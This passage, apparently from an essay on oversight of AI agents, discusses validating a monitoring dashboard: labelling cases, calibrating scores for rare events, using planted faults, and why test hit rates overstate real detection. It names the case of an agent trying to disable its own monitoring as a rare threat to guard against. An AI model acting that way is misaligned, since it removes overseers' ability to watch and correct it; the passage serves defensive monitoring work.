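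A small firm could rely on the vendor's tests of whether operators understand the display, since the results may apply to many customers. It would still have to label some of its own cases, because the vendor can't know what the firm's traffic is like. If it can't do that, it should use the score only to decide what to read first, and keep "not validated" on the screen.

Some of the worst events are so rare that the company has no real examples to label, so it can't calibrate a score for them. Planted faults are only a partial substitute. Even if operators catch all 50 planted examples of an agent trying to disable its own monitoring, they might still miss up to about 6% of similar attempts, and real attempts may be different. The dashboard should show the detection rate for such events as unknown. The company also needs protection that doesn't depend on the score, such as denying the agent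 permission to change its monitoring.

A third objection is that artificial tests probably overstate how much operators catch in ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted faults are also far more common in a test than real faults are on a dashboard. Research on baggage screeners suggests that people miss more threats when threats are rare because they become less ready to report one. In signal-detection terms, the reporting threshold (c) changes, so sensitivity (d′) is more likely than the hit rate to carry over from the test to the job. Spreading a few planted faults over weeks of normal work would give a more realistic hit rate, but it takes longer.

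Because of this bias, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If operators who suspect a test still miss half of the planted faults, they will probably do no better during normal work, unless the planted faults were unusually hard to detect. If they catch nearly all of them, the company has reason to start using the dashboard, but it should keep auditing the cases that nobody flagged.
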